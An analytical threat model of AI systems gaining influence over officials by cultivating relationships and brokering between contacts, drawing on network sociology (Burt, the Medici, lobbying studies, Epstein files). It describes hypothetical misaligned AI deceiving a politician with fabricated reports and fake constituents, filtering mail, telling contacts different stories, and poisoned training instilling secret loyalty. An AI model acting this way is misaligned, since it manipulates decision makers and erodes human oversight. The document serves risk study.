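# AI systems that gain influence by cultivating relationships with decision makers

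## What the threat is and which steps it needs

An AI system might gain influence over public or corporate decisions by building lasting personal relationships with the people who make them. Most of the contact would be in writing, through emails, direct messages and comments on drafts. This is a threat model, an account of how a harm could come about that is detailed enough for people to check its parts against evidence. Nobody has documented a complete case. Lobbyists and intelligence officers have long worked through relationships, and AI mainly makes such relationships easier to maintain.

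A decision maker is either a person whose choices bind an institution, such as a minister or a chief executive, or a gatekeeper, a staff member who controls which people and information reach that person. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as searching, writing and sending messages, with little human direction. The principal of an agent, human or AI, is the person or organisation it acts for.

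Access is the ability to get a decision maker's attention, such as a reply or a meeting. Influence is a change in the decision maker's beliefs or actions that would not have happened without the contact. A legislator who takes a lobbyist's call and then votes as planned has given the lobbyist access but not influence. Leverage is influence that its holder can use again because the decision maker relies on, trusts or owes them. Cultivation means building a relationship over time in order to use it later. Someone who has cultivated several people can also act as a broker, connecting people or groups that have no direct tie to each other (network researchers call the missing tie a structural hole).

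### Six steps

For an AI system that starts out as a stranger, six things have to happen in order.

1. A message reaches the decision maker, past the spam filter and the gatekeepers.
2. The decision maker replies, and keeps replying.
3. Trust forms, so that the decision maker stops checking everything the AI writes.
4. The decision maker comes to rely on the AI, or to feel in its debt.
5. The AI uses that position to change a decision, or to connect its contacts with one another.
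6. The effects add up over many decisions or many people, and nobody notices in time to stop them.

The whole sequence is less likely to succeed than any single step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five steps succeeds half the time once the one before it has. About 3 attempts in 100 would then end in a changed decision or a new connection. At that rate, an AI agent that wrote to ten thousand people would succeed about 300 times, but a committee that regulates computer chips might have only twenty members, and the expected number of successes among them is below one. Writing to everybody also makes it more likely that two recipients will compare notes, which spoils the last step. Being able to send many messages easily therefore helps an AI less here than it would in advertising or fraud.

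### From companion chatbots to the politician's office

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) predicted the middle of this chain, in which AI systems form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. They define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, and they deliberately leave intent out of the definition. One of their cases is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had never intended. If attachment can arise without a plan, the AI needs a plan only when it uses the relationship.

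Burtell and Woodside drew much of their evidence from companion chatbots. Xiaoice, which Microsoft first developed in Asia, averaged 23 conversational turns per session in an in-house study, compared with nine for text messages between people. Users of Replika, another companion, began sharing intimate details of their lives fairly quickly, although Replika then had no long-term memory. Burtell and Woodside also listed an AI's advantages over a human persuader. It can draft many replies and send the most promising, it does not tire, and it can check in as often as works best. They listed as disadvantages its lack of a body and of first-hand experience, and people's distrust of new technology. They left open whether people conform to a machine's opinion in private as they do to the opinions of those around them.

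The targets in that paper are mostly consumers and voters. In one hypothetical, a virtual romantic partner asks the user about a televised debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a January 2026 forum post, shifted the setting to government. "Misaligned" describes an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The post's author, Cody Rushing, works on AI security at Redwood Research, according to MATS's *Cody Rushing* page. Rushing was writing about AIs that outperform people at every remote job, and had seen participants in tabletop exercises about such a future underestimate how persuasive those systems would be.

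Rushing's example concerns a busy politician and an AI that is trying to turn the politician against a longtime adviser. The politician had earlier dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapsed. The AI spent hours helping to repair the damage, and the politician learned to listen to it. Now the AI reports that the adviser is secretly working against the politician, and over the following month more evidence seems to support this. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think-tank report, which the AI fabricated, uses persuasive graphs to show that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently wrong. The politician receives messages from constituents, some of whom do not exist, demanding action on the very issue the adviser said to ignore.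 When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the worst counterarguments available.

The story is useful for its order of events, but it is invented, so it is no evidence of how often this would work. By the time the AI lies, the politician already trusts and relies on it, and the lie doesn't have to be especially eloquent because it looks like all the good advice that came before it. Rushing also claims less than the title suggests, namely that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly outside the range of accepted opinion, but could not convince them that 1+1=3.

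Later, more formal work also covers AI systems that target decision makers. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviours for which developers can test models, includes "Leadership Manipulation", in which a model identifies key decision makers and tailors its messages to them. One sign is that the model gives different people different information, for example by disparaging safety objections to executives while appearing compliant to safety engineers. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) developed five scenarios in which AI persuades people, such as researchers inside a leading AI company, to make decisions that weaken the oversight of AI. Experts disagreed about the risk because they held different views on how well AI persuasion works in different settings.

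### Four variants

The AI in Rushing's story is an office assistant, an AI system that a decision maker or their staff choose to use for advice, drafting or summaries. Because the politician invited it in, it skips the start of the chain, where it would have to get past a filter and get a first reply. It gains trust by doing ordinary useful work. If it also summarises the mail, it becomes a gatekeeper, with some control over whether anybody notices what it does. The assistant is a threat if it pursues goals its training has disposed it towards, or the goals of someone who tampered with it, instead of serving the office that uses it. Rushing allows for both, and gives an example of tampering in which a foreign state poisons a model's training to instil a secret loyalty.

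An AI correspondent has none of these advantages. It is an AI agent that writes to people who did not ask for its help and tries to keep the exchange going. Some correspondents say openly that they are AI, as did the agent that emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin. Such a correspondent has to go through all six steps, and many recipients will stop reading when they see the word "AI". But it has no false identity to protect, so the relationship can't end because the recipient discovers it is an AI. Disclosure doesn't fully protect the recipient either. As Burtell and Woodside point out, an AI may still persuade people who know it is not human. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the correspondent serves its own goals, those of someone who tampered with it, or those of a principal who set it running and stays in the background.

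An AI that poses as a human can get a first reply more easily, but it still needs all six steps, and the relationship is more fragile because a request for a phone call or a coffee can expose the AI. It can keep up the pretence fairly well through text alone. Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, and Meta revealed that it was an AI only afterwards. But a minister's staff have far more reason than players of an online game to check who a correspondent works for. The obvious user of this variant is a human principal with something to hide, though an AI pursuing its own goals or a tamperer's could also adopt a false name.

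An AI agent can also work openly for a human principal, as when a lobbying firm has an agent write to legislators under the firm's name. The agent then pursues the firm's goals and relies on the firm's reputation. This shortens the early steps considerably, because a legislator who already takes the firm's calls will probably read its agent's emails. Any favour the agent does leaves the legislator obliged to the firm. The sender does not need to hide, although the combined scale of thousands of such contacts might still go unnoticed. Political campaigns already try something similar with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that use AI texting to hear from more people than before, and sometimes to persuade them.

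### Objections

One commenter on Rushing's post saw little new in this threat, because governments have always taken advice from people whose interests differ from theirs. Human technical advisers overstate the dangers of their own field and have political leanings, and politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, yet democracies have survived. To the commenter, an AI adviser would be one more biased expert. The commenter thought the situation would become dangerous only if decision makers could no longer follow the issues, even with rival advisers arguing each side, and the simple default choices had also become catastrophic. They also doubted that AI developers would let their systems speak freely on the biggest questions.

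Rushing answered that an AI would be both adviser and executive assistant, so much of what the decision maker reads would pass through it. Rushing thinks misaligned human advisers have done limited harm because each could influence only a few decision makers, who still judged for themselves whether the advice was true and what the adviser stood to gain. I find no fault with this argument when it is applied to AI office assistants, but it is much weaker for AI correspondents.

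 A correspondent arrives as one voice among many and cannot hide the others, so there the comparison with human advisers mostly stands.

By the end of the exchange, the commenter granted that people would be strongly tempted to defer on every question to AIs well beyond the best human strategists, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for that. In the commenter's view, the real problem would be how to build advisers that deserve the deference. Rushing had written earlier that the AI might not need to be that good at persuasion, since a lot of the effect would come from a visible record of success and from control over information. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how an office should defend itself. If the problem is deference, staff trained to spot manipulative messages will see nothing wrong, and the office has to keep enough judgement of its own to decide without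 the AI.

A different objection is that other people would resist. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, opens with a friend's argument that power is something like an efficient market, in which rivals have already taken the easy gains, and that people, unlike software, adapt to a new trick once they have seen it. The post replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained power despite these obstacles. An AI could back many human proxies, drop those who fail, and wait years for a crisis. The heads of AI companies would be the first targets, because they already expect good things from AI and their products reach almost everyone.

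History shows that one person can take over a state, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could arrange a takeover by correspondence. The dictators who succeeded had parties and armies, and the post concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. One reader added that superhuman persuasion may arrive late, because evolution has shaped human minds for persuading each other far more than for mathematics. Another thought the AI need not be clever, because a likeable one could bring together talented people who would never otherwise have cooperated, and they would do the remaining work. Acting as a broker in this way would require much less advanced technology.

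Rushing also argues that people may not catch on, because corrections often fail to reach the person who needs them, or reach them and have no effect. An assistant that filters someone's mail can make it more likely that corrections never arrive. A rival AI might expose the lie, but only if it had both a reason to and a way of being heard. Rushing doesn't settle whether a rival would have both, and this may be the most important open question in the argument.

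### Catastrophe, or cheaper lobbying

A later government can usually correct a bad decision, so those who consider this threat catastrophic are thinking mainly of decisions about AI itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments that came to see advanced AI as unacceptably dangerous could still restrain it. The paper describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and verify each other's compliance. That regime could become impossible if chips spread too widely to track, better algorithms let small clusters train dangerous models, somebody trained such a model before the rules existed, or political support declined.

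Some of these changes are close to permanent, and nobody knows in advance where the points of no return lie. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and no state can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Barnett rates creating a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible.

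Barnett mentions AI persuasion only as something companies might use on public opinion, so applying the argument to AI systems that befriend officials is an inference, though a fairly direct one. If some losses are permanent, an AI would not need to keep its influence over a few officials for long. Delaying an export rule or discrediting one safety adviser might be enough if a company finished a dangerous training run in the meantime. When pressed to name the catastrophe, Rushing gave a similar answer, describing many decisions that are catastrophic together though none is catastrophic alone. All this makes the large assumption that a handful of relationships can change decisions that companies, parties and rival states are also trying to influence.

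A milder outcome would resemble cheaper lobbying. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes researchers who think highly persuasive AI could concentrate influence among people who are already powerful, but could also help public defenders, small charities and grassroots activists against richer opponents if it were cheap and widely available. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, expects no great effect on election results in the near future and worries instead about a steady erosion of trust in institutions. Similarly, a legislator's office that can no longer tell which letters come from constituents might stop reading them. The AI correspondents would then fail at the first step, and constituents would lose their access too.

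## Theory: what a broker's position gives and why it is hard to keep

An AI agent that wrote regularly to a regulator, a chip company and two rival legislators would soon have information that none of them had shared with the others, and it could choose what to pass on. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied what people gain from such a position. Almost all their evidence comes from people at work, many of them managers and bankers, so applying it to an AI is an inference.

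### Weak ties and structural holes

Granovetter (1973) argued in *The Strength of Weak Ties* that losing the average weak tie (an acquaintance) would damage the flow of information more than losing the average strong one (a close friend). Close friends tend to have the same friends, so if a rumour passes only between close friends, many people will hear it two or three times and it will probably stay within a few cliques. A rumour that passes between acquaintances travels further because acquaintances move in different circles. Granovetter (1983) later described the acquaintance as a bridge between two tight groups of friends that would otherwise have no connection.

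In 1992 the sociologist Ronald Burt shifted attention from the strength of a tie to the gap it crosses, which he called a structural hole. In his account, weak ties are useful because they often cross structural holes, and a strong tie across the same hole would work too. According to *Network Structure of Advantage* (Burt 2012), holes arise because people who work together develop jargon and shared assumptions, until much of what they know makes little sense to outsiders. The groups on either side of a hole may know that the other exists, but each pays attention to its own affairs.

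Burt and others claim that a person who bridges a structural hole gains three things. The first is earlier and broader information. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, explain that such information is valuable because it is scarce locally, so whoever has it can solve problems that the group's own knowledge cannot. The second is control over what passes between the two sides. A broker has much influence over whose interests a meeting serves, and can present different beliefs and a different identity to each contact. The third is better ideas, since a routine practice in one group may be new and useful in another.

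### What Burt found among managers

In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) tested these claims on the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. In a web survey, he asked each of them for one idea to improve the supply chain and for the names of the people they discussed their work with, and 455 replied. He then scored each manager's network constraint, which is low for brokers and reaches its maximum of 100 for someone who has only one contact or whose contacts all talk to one another. Two senior managers rated the ideas from one to five without knowing who had written them.

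Ideas from the least constrained third of managers had an average rating of 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the most constrained third. Both judges dismissed 14% of the ideas from the first group and 43% from the second. A manager's rank, age and education did not predict the value of the idea once Burt controlled for constraint. Brokers' careers also went better. In the year after the survey, 42% of managers received a promotion or an above-average raise. Burt estimated the chance at 68% for a manager with a constraint score of 10 and 28% for one with a score of 100.

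These are correlations from one company. Able managers may attract contacts from other departments, in which case ability would explain both the network and the ideas. Burt's one direct check on this used the grades that 114 of the managers had received in a leadership course. The grades did not predict the value of their ideas once the model included constraint. This is some evidence against the ability explanation, but a course grade is a rough measure of ability. Burt also grants that a network cannot cause anything by itself, because it is only the setting in which people act.

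The managers left many opportunities to connect separate groups unused. Among the 89 most senior people, only 15 of 514 discussion ties ran between different business units, although the company rewarded bridging such gaps with pay and promotions. Managers with a good idea mostly discussed it with close colleagues who already knew each other. If similar gaps persist in government, an outsider that can write to everyone might find many of them.

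An AI may not need structural holes, however. Aral and Van Alstyne studied email at a small firm of headhunters and, as Burt reports, found that brokers exchanged more diverse information. But headhunters in closed networks also performed well when they exchanged diverse information. Burt concludes that the diversity of information predicts performance, and that holes only indicate who is likely to have it. An AI that has read very widely already has some of this diversity before it writes to anybody, but it lacks private information, such as which amendment a committee chair will quietly drop.

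### What an introduction costs

Betweenness, a measure that Linton Freeman proposed in 1977, counts the pairs of people whom a broker connects. A broker with four contacts who do not know each other connects six pairs and scores 6. If someone else also connects one of those pairs, each broker gets half a point for it. Over a whole network, a person's betweenness is the sum, across all pairs of other people, of the share of shortest paths between them that run through that person.

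Burt's constraint measures how far a broker depends on contacts who are themselves connected. For person i it is

c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is contact j's share of the time and energy that i spends on all ties. The inner sum adds i's indirect dependence on j through every other contact q who also spends time and energy on j. Squaring the total gives extra weight to any contact on whom i depends heavily.

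If a broker has equal ties to four contacts, A, B, C and D, every p_ij is 0.25. When none of the contacts know each other, the inner sum is zero and constraint is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If the broker then introduces A to B, and each of them divides their ties equally between the broker and the other, the broker's dependence on each rises to 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, and constraint rises to about 0.41. If all four contacts know each other, and each divides their ties equally among the broker and the other three, the broker's dependence on each contact is 0.4375 and constraint is about 0.77.

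| Ties among the four contacts | Pairs that only the broker connects | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None know each other | 6 | 0.25 |
| A and B know each other | 5 | 0.41 |
| All know each other | 0 | 0.77 |

The broker loses one pair in six by making the introduction, but constraint rises by more than half, because A and B can now compare what the broker told them or make a deal without the broker. A quarrel with A may also turn into a quarrel with B. The broker can repair the damage by adding two contacts who know nobody else in the network, which would bring constraint down to about 0.24, slightly below where it started. A broker who makes contacts easily can therefore make introductions freely.

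### Five roles and two strategies

A broker's opportunities also depend on which groups the broker belongs to. Kwon, Rondi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, reviewed 170 studies of brokerage. They describe five roles that Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez distinguished and that the two used in a study of American health policy:

- A coordinator connects members of the broker's own group.
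- A gatekeeper takes in knowledge from another group and passes it to the broker's own.
- A representative carries the knowledge of the broker's own group to another.
- An itinerant broker connects two members of a group to which the broker does not belong.
- A liaison connects members of two different groups and belongs to neither.

An AI correspondent is an outsider to everyone it writes to, so it can fill only the last two roles. An office assistant works inside one office and could fill any of the first three. An agent that writes openly for a lobbying firm is a representative.

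A broker in any role can keep contacts apart or bring them together. The older literature calls a broker who keeps them apart the *tertius gaudens*, the third who benefits. This broker might play two suppliers off against each other, or learn a technique from one firm and sell it to another. The *tertius iungens*, the third who joins, introduces people and helps them work together. Some of these brokers become unnecessary after the introduction, and others remain essential to the joint work. Kwon and colleagues cite an argument that keeping contacts apart works better in competitive markets, and joining them works better where people already cooperate.

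An AI with its own aims has reason to keep its contacts apart if it wants to keep its position as broker, and to connect them if it wants to get something done. The forum reader who imagined a likeable AI assembling talented people was describing a *tertius iungens*, a broker who connects others. If those people share the AI's aim, it loses little when they no longer need it. An AI that tells each contact a different story has to keep them apart for as long as the stories matter.

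### The Medici

The most famous case of political power through brokerage is the rise of the Medici in Renaissance Florence. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, used historians' records of marriages, business partnerships, loans and friendships to map the ties among the city's elite families. The map showed gaps within the elite that only the Medici spanned. Their party combined groups with conflicting interests, yet it acted together, and in 1434 Cosimo de' Medici used it to take over the state.

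Cosimo almost never gave a public speech, and held the city's highest office for only three two-month terms. People who came to plead with him usually left with a polite promise to look into the matter. When the politician Neri Capponi asked him to speak more clearly, Cosimo answered, "Learn my language!" Rivals could not tell what he wanted, and each group saw in him what it hoped to see. Padgett and Ansell call this robust action, which means keeping one's options open while opponents have to commit themselves. People brought Cosimo requests and tried to guess his interests and serve them.

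Padgett and Ansell also argue that Cosimo did not plan all this. In their account, the party formed around him for other reasons, and he realised what it could do only later, during a war with Milan. An AI agent that helped many people for ordinary reasons could likewise end up in a powerful position before it, or anyone behind it, had a use for one, and a search for evidence of an early plot would then find nothing.

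The case is still weak evidence about AI. It covers one family that succeeded, and other families may have bridged gaps without gaining influence. Cosimo also ran a bank with business across Europe, and his relatives had married into other elite families. Padgett and Ansell write that robust action will not work for just anyone. Cosimo could leave few words behind, which is harder for an AI that exists only through its messages, and two people who receive its replies can compare them.

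### Why brokers lose their position

Most relationships that bridge a hole, connecting people who have no mutual contacts, end quickly. Burt studied bankers and analysts at a large financial organisation, using four years of annual reviews that contained 46,231 evaluations of colleagues. Of the new bridging relationships, 92% had lapsed a year later, compared with 53% of new relationships between people with mutual contacts. The gap had almost disappeared after the third year, by which time two people knew each other well enough to do without mutual contacts.

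Kwon and colleagues report three explanations from Stovel, Golub and Meyersson Milgrom (2011) for why a broker's position is hard to keep. Many bridges are weak ties, which break easily. A broker may face conflicting demands from the two sides. And because a broker can profit from what each side does not know, both sides have reason to distrust the broker. When a quarrel breaks out, there is often no mutual friend to settle it. Kwon and colleagues also cite evidence that a broker's returns from a lasting bridge shrink over time as the contacts become less dependent on the broker, so brokers have to keep finding new holes to bridge.

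Competition also removes the advantage. According to Buskens and van de Rijt (2008), cited in the same review, nobody can keep a structural advantage in the long run if everyone in the network tries to be a broker. In the example above, if a rival broker also befriends all four contacts, the first broker's betweenness falls from 6 to 3, and any contact who dislikes the first broker's terms can go to the rival.

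A broker also needs standing. Burt found that among high-status people in a software company, pay fell steeply as constraint rose, with a correlation of −0.96. Among low-status people the correlation was −0.03, so bridging holes brought them no extra pay. At the electronics company with the 673 managers, a one-point rise in constraint went with about $700 less in annual salary for an executive and $1 less for a manager of the lowest rank. In another sample, from a large electronics company, women and junior men with brokers' networks were promoted later than those without. Burt's remedy for such people is to borrow a sponsor's standing by working through a well-placed partner who knows all the same contacts.

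Investment bankers whom few colleagues knew also gained from brokerage if those few rated them highly. But keeping a good reputation depends on colleagues talking to one another. The correlation between a banker's reputation in one year and the next was 0.73 when the colleagues who rated the banker also dealt with one another, but 0.09 when they had no contact. Without that contact, almost nothing of the impression the banker had made remained a year later.

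Befriending a broker, such as a minister's well-connected aide, does not automatically give an outsider the benefit of the broker's connections. Burt (2007) found that having contacts who were brokers brought no extra benefit beyond that of a person's own brokerage. Some later studies did find a benefit, but only where those contacts had something new to offer and were willing to share it.

Across the 170 studies, Kwon and colleagues found that brokerage mostly benefits the broker, while results for the contacts are mixed. Job seekers who go through an intermediary are more likely to be hired, but other brokers keep some of the value they create. Brokers don't always benefit either. One study found that firms whose alliances spanned more structural holes went on to obtain fewer patents, because brokerage undermined trust between firms. Only 23 of the 170 studies looked at what brokers do,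 as opposed to where they sit in a network. This is a serious gap because the threat considered here consists of behaviour, such as writing, flattering and withholding.

### If the broker is an AI

Kwon and colleagues excluded research on nonhuman networks from their review, and none of the studies above had an AI as the broker, so what follows is inference from theory.

Human brokers have limited time, which is why constraint measures how they divide it. An AI agent can write to its hundredth contact as carefully as to its first. A hundred equal contacts who did not know each other would give it a constraint score of 0.01, and one introduction would hardly change that. It could introduce many of them to each other and still have holes left to bridge. But such a low score would be a poor measure of its power, because the limit is now the contacts' attention. A minister who has two minutes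 a week for email still has only two minutes, however much the AI can write. If most new bridges fail within a year, an AI can replace them only while there are decision makers who have not yet ignored it, and on a committee of twenty it would soon run out.

Memory is a clearer advantage for an AI. People are poor at seeing structural holes and tend to assume that their contacts know each other, according to research that Kwon and colleagues cite. An agent that kept every message could notice that two officials in different ministries had described the same problem a year apart. It could also resume a lapsed correspondence without having forgotten anything. Still, it would see only the ties that people mention in writing. Two officials who have lunch together every week may never mention it, and an AI that told them different things would not know that they could easily compare what it had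 said.

An AI might also escape a rule that limits human brokers. Granovetter argued that someone with strong ties to two people will rarely keep them apart for long, since the two are likely to meet and become friends. They meet partly because friends share meals, offices and parties, and a private correspondence with an AI creates no such occasions. An AI could therefore be close to many people who never meet, and combine the trust that comes with strong ties with the control that comes with structural holes, the gaps between people who aren't connected, which few people can do. If this proved true, it would be the largest change to the theory, but it assumes that people can form strong ties with an AI, which experiments would need to test.

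Suppose one principal runs fifty copies of an agent, each writing to a different official. If the copies share a memory, they act as one broker with fifty contacts and up to 1,225 pairs to connect. If they share nothing, each has only one contact and none of them is a broker. Copies that work together do not compete with each other, so they avoid the problem that Buskens and van de Rijt describe. But other companies, parties and governments can run agents just as cheaply, and the officials would then have many brokers to choose from. An official who catches one copy lying also has reason to distrust the other forty-nine, if the official knows they are connected.

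An AI correspondent's greatest weakness is its standing. In Burt's account, people trust each other more easily in closed networks because bad behaviour becomes known and damages the offender's reputation. A sender that can drop its name and start again under another has little to lose, so a sensible recipient will discount its promises. A correspondent that kept one name for years, with a known principal behind it, could build a reputation, but only if its contacts talked to each other about it. Those conversations would also reveal any contradictions in what it had told them. An honest correspondent could accept that risk, but a deceptive one would have to choose between building a reputation and keeping its deception secret.

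An office assistant has much less trouble being accepted as a broker, because it borrows the standing of the office that installed it. Burt remarks that "the boss asked me to" is reason enough for colleagues to accept a boss as a broker. A request that an assistant sends in a minister's name carries some of the same authority, even if the minister never read it. The assistant may also know which people in the office don't speak to each other. If the same assistant served several rival offices and could carry information between them, it would hold a position few human staff could, since rivals rarely let one person work for both sides. Whether it could carry that information depends on how its developer separates one customer's data from another's.

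## Network studies of influential people and their brokers

The managers and bankers whom Burt studied worked for organisations that wanted their departments to cooperate. In politics, many of the people a broker might connect are opponents, who have reason to ask whose side the broker is on. Researchers have mapped several networks of lobbyists, officials and company directors, and brokers do better in some than in others.

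### Washington

Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould, who distinguished the five broker roles, tested them on American health policy in a 1994 article. They used a survey in which more than a hundred organisations, including professional associations, congressional committees and federal agencies, reported whom they discussed health policy with and whom they considered especially influential. Organisations that linked others tended to be seen as more influential. But government bodies gained this reputation from linking others only if they took no public position on the disputed issues.

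A reputation for influence is weaker evidence than a changed decision, and organisations may attract contacts because everyone considers them powerful. Still, the result matters for an AI correspondent, which would also mediate between groups it doesn't belong to. If it argued openly for an outcome, one side would probably stop treating it as neutral. It could keep the role for longer by hiding its preference, but then it could steer the outcome only indirectly, for example by choosing what to pass on.

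*The Hollow Core*, a 1993 book by John Heinz, Edward Laumann, Robert Nelson and Robert Salisbury, examines lobbying in Washington. In the early 1980s they interviewed about 800 lobbyists and other representatives, and about 300 government officials, who worked on agriculture, energy, health or labour policy. They asked the representatives which prominent people in their field they dealt with, and drew maps that placed people with similar contacts close together. A few brokers who connected everybody would have appeared in the middle, but in all four fields the middle was almost empty. The representatives formed a rough ring, dealing mostly with nearby allies and seldom with the opposite side.

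The centre might be empty because no human lobbyist had the time or the contacts to bridge such a large structural hole, which could be an opportunity for an AI agent. It might also be empty because opponents don't want a go-between, or don't need one when both sides can talk to the same officials. The maps alone don't show which explanation is right. The finding about neutral agencies counts somewhat against an opportunity for AI agents, since it suggests that people in these disputes care whether a mediator has taken sides. Salisbury also argued that as the number of interest groups in Washington rises, each has less influence on any single issue. The same would presumably apply to AI agents if many groups used them.

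Some political networks do have a centre. Researchers who mapped lawyers active in American conservative politics found a core of prominent people who connected business interests with religious conservatives. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, seems to have helped bring the lawyers together. The lawyers were already broadly on the same side, though, which makes a mediator much easier to accept.

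Lobbyists can get access to policymakers through other lobbyists, even without a central position of their own. *The Strength of Weak Ties in Lobbying Networks* (Carpenter, Esterling and Lazer, 1998) used data on health-care lobbying in the 1970s and 1980s and found that policy information passed more through acquaintances than through close, trusted contacts. A lobbyist's access also depended on the access of the lobbyists they knew. An AI system might therefore do better by first getting to know well-connected lobbyists than by writing to a minister, and it might not need anyone to become deeply attached to it.

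Acquaintances may be less useful when everybody wants the same information. In *The Strength of Strong Ties*, Carpenter, Esterling and Lazer (2003) simulated interest groups deciding how to divide their time among contacts. The groups collected acquaintances when few of them needed information, and put more effort into close friendships as more of them needed it. One plausible reason is that people flooded with requests answer their friends first. If so, an AI system with a thousand acquaintances would get the least help from them in a crisis, when it could gain the most.

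In a 2004 article on who informs whom in Washington, the same three researchers analysed more than 40,000 pairs of lobbyists, agencies and congressional staff in health and energy policy. Lobbyists mostly passed information to those who shared their preferences, and were more likely to inform someone with whom they had a mutual contact. An AI that starts as a stranger has no mutual contacts, but it could pretend to share each recipient's preferences.

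### Denmark's company directors

The Washington studies relied on people's own reports of whom they knew. *The Hardcore Brokers* (Henriksen, Lunding and colleagues, 2025) instead used Denmark's official register of company boards to study nearly 200,000 directors of about 118,000 boards between 2010 and 2015. Earlier research on corporate elites had covered only the largest companies.

For each month, Henriksen and colleagues connected directors who sat on a board together and then searched for brokers. A director counted as a broker if each of their fellow directors led, on average, to at least one other person with whom the director did not share a board. The researchers removed everyone who failed this test and repeated it on the rest, since removing people changes the scores of those who remain. The first round eliminated 77% of the largest connected group, and later rounds another 20%.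 About 1,550 brokers remained in an average month. The researchers then removed the least connected brokers layer by layer until they reached a dense core, which averaged 278 members.

They compared these directors with the membership lists of 650 government committees, where business representatives, officials and unions help shape Danish legislation. The average director had a 0.7% chance of sitting on one. The table gives the increase in that chance, in percentage points, compared with directors outside the largest connected group.

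| Position in the network | No other factors considered | All controls included |
|---|---|---|
| Dense core | 24 | 2.5 |
| Other brokers | 6 | 1.6 |
| Connected, but not brokers | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The controls cover the size of a director's companies, the number of boards they sat on, their education, wealth and family background, and whether they had led a business association or a union or held elected office. About nine-tenths of the core's advantage disappears once the model includes all of these. The remaining 2.5 points are more than three times the average director's chance of a seat. This figure might understate the value of the network, because some directors may have come to lead a business association through their connections. It might also overstate it, because no register records how persuasive or well liked a person is.

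Henriksen and colleagues think connections mostly come before committee seats, and they usually measured committee membership in a later period than board positions. But they do not claim to have shown strict causation, since a committee seat can also bring new contacts and invitations to join boards. A seat is a form of access, and they did not measure whether its holder changed any law.

The most encouraging result for an outsider is that core directors from small companies were at least as likely to join a committee as those from large ones. Of the directors in the core, 35% had no seat on the board of any of Denmark's 500 largest companies. So a good network can make up for a lack of economic weight. But this network was unusual because its members bridged separate groups and were also closely tied to one another, which gave them both a broker's reach and the reputation that comes from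 colleagues who talk. An AI that wrote privately to the same 278 people would have the reach but not that kind of reputation.

### The network of Jeffrey Epstein

None of these studies shows what brokers wrote to the people they connected. Researchers can read much of what Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, wrote to the people he connected. Federal prosecutors date his sexual abuse of minors to the early 2000s. In 2008 he pleaded guilty to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor, and served 13 months. He died in jail in August 2019, a month after his arrest on federal sex trafficking charges. Investigators have identified more than 1,000 victims. The US Department of Justice published over three million pages of its files on him on January 30, 2026. Researchers have this record only because of what he did to those victims. The files mention many people only in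 passing, and appearing in them is not evidence of wrongdoing.

In *Him Too?*, Gertsberg, Pagel and Volkova (2026) searched about 1.3 million of the documents for the names of 92,698 people who had been chief executives or directors of American public companies between 2006 and 2019. A language model read each match and recorded a contact only if the person had clearly corresponded with Epstein or the document explicitly mentioned a meeting between them. The Justice Department had redacted most email addresses, so the researchers dropped everyone with one of the 100 most common American surnames to avoid confusing people who share a name. Of the 82,540 people who remained, 2,338 had at least one contact and 841 appeared in five or more documents that recorded one. The number of emails peaked in 2013, five years after Epstein's conviction.

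The study measured how links through Epstein changed the network of company boards, using 247 large companies that stayed in the S&P 500 throughout the period. When two companies were linked only if they shared a director, the network had 1,518 links, or 5% of all possible pairs. Adding a link between every two companies that each had a director in contact with Epstein raised the number to 11,870, or 39% of pairs. The average distance between two companies fell from 2.66 steps to 1.72.

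Most of this increase comes from how the links were drawn. Of the 247 companies, 149 had at least one director who had corresponded with or met Epstein. Linking every pair of these companies produces 11,026 links, 93% of the final total, even if their directors had never heard of each other. On a similar measure, shared Harvard degrees made the network almost 19 times as dense, and contact with Epstein made it almost 12 times as dense. Having a Harvard graduate on each board does not necessarily mean that two companies have a working relationship.

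The added links also don't distinguish directors whom Epstein introduced from directors who never met, so they measure how many pairs he could have introduced and give little indication of how many he did. The files do show that he made introductions. His calendar for one day in January 2017 includes meetings with people linked to several large financial institutions.

### Did the contacts change how companies behaved?

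Gertsberg and colleagues also tested whether companies with connected directors had more incidents such as fraud, discrimination and labour disputes, using a database of reports from the media, regulators and campaign groups. When a company had one more director in frequent contact with Epstein, it had on average 1.57 more incidents the following year than its own record would predict. The average company had 2.77 incidents a year. Lawsuits and regulatory penalties followed a similar pattern, so heavier press coverage of connected companies probably doesn't explain the whole result.

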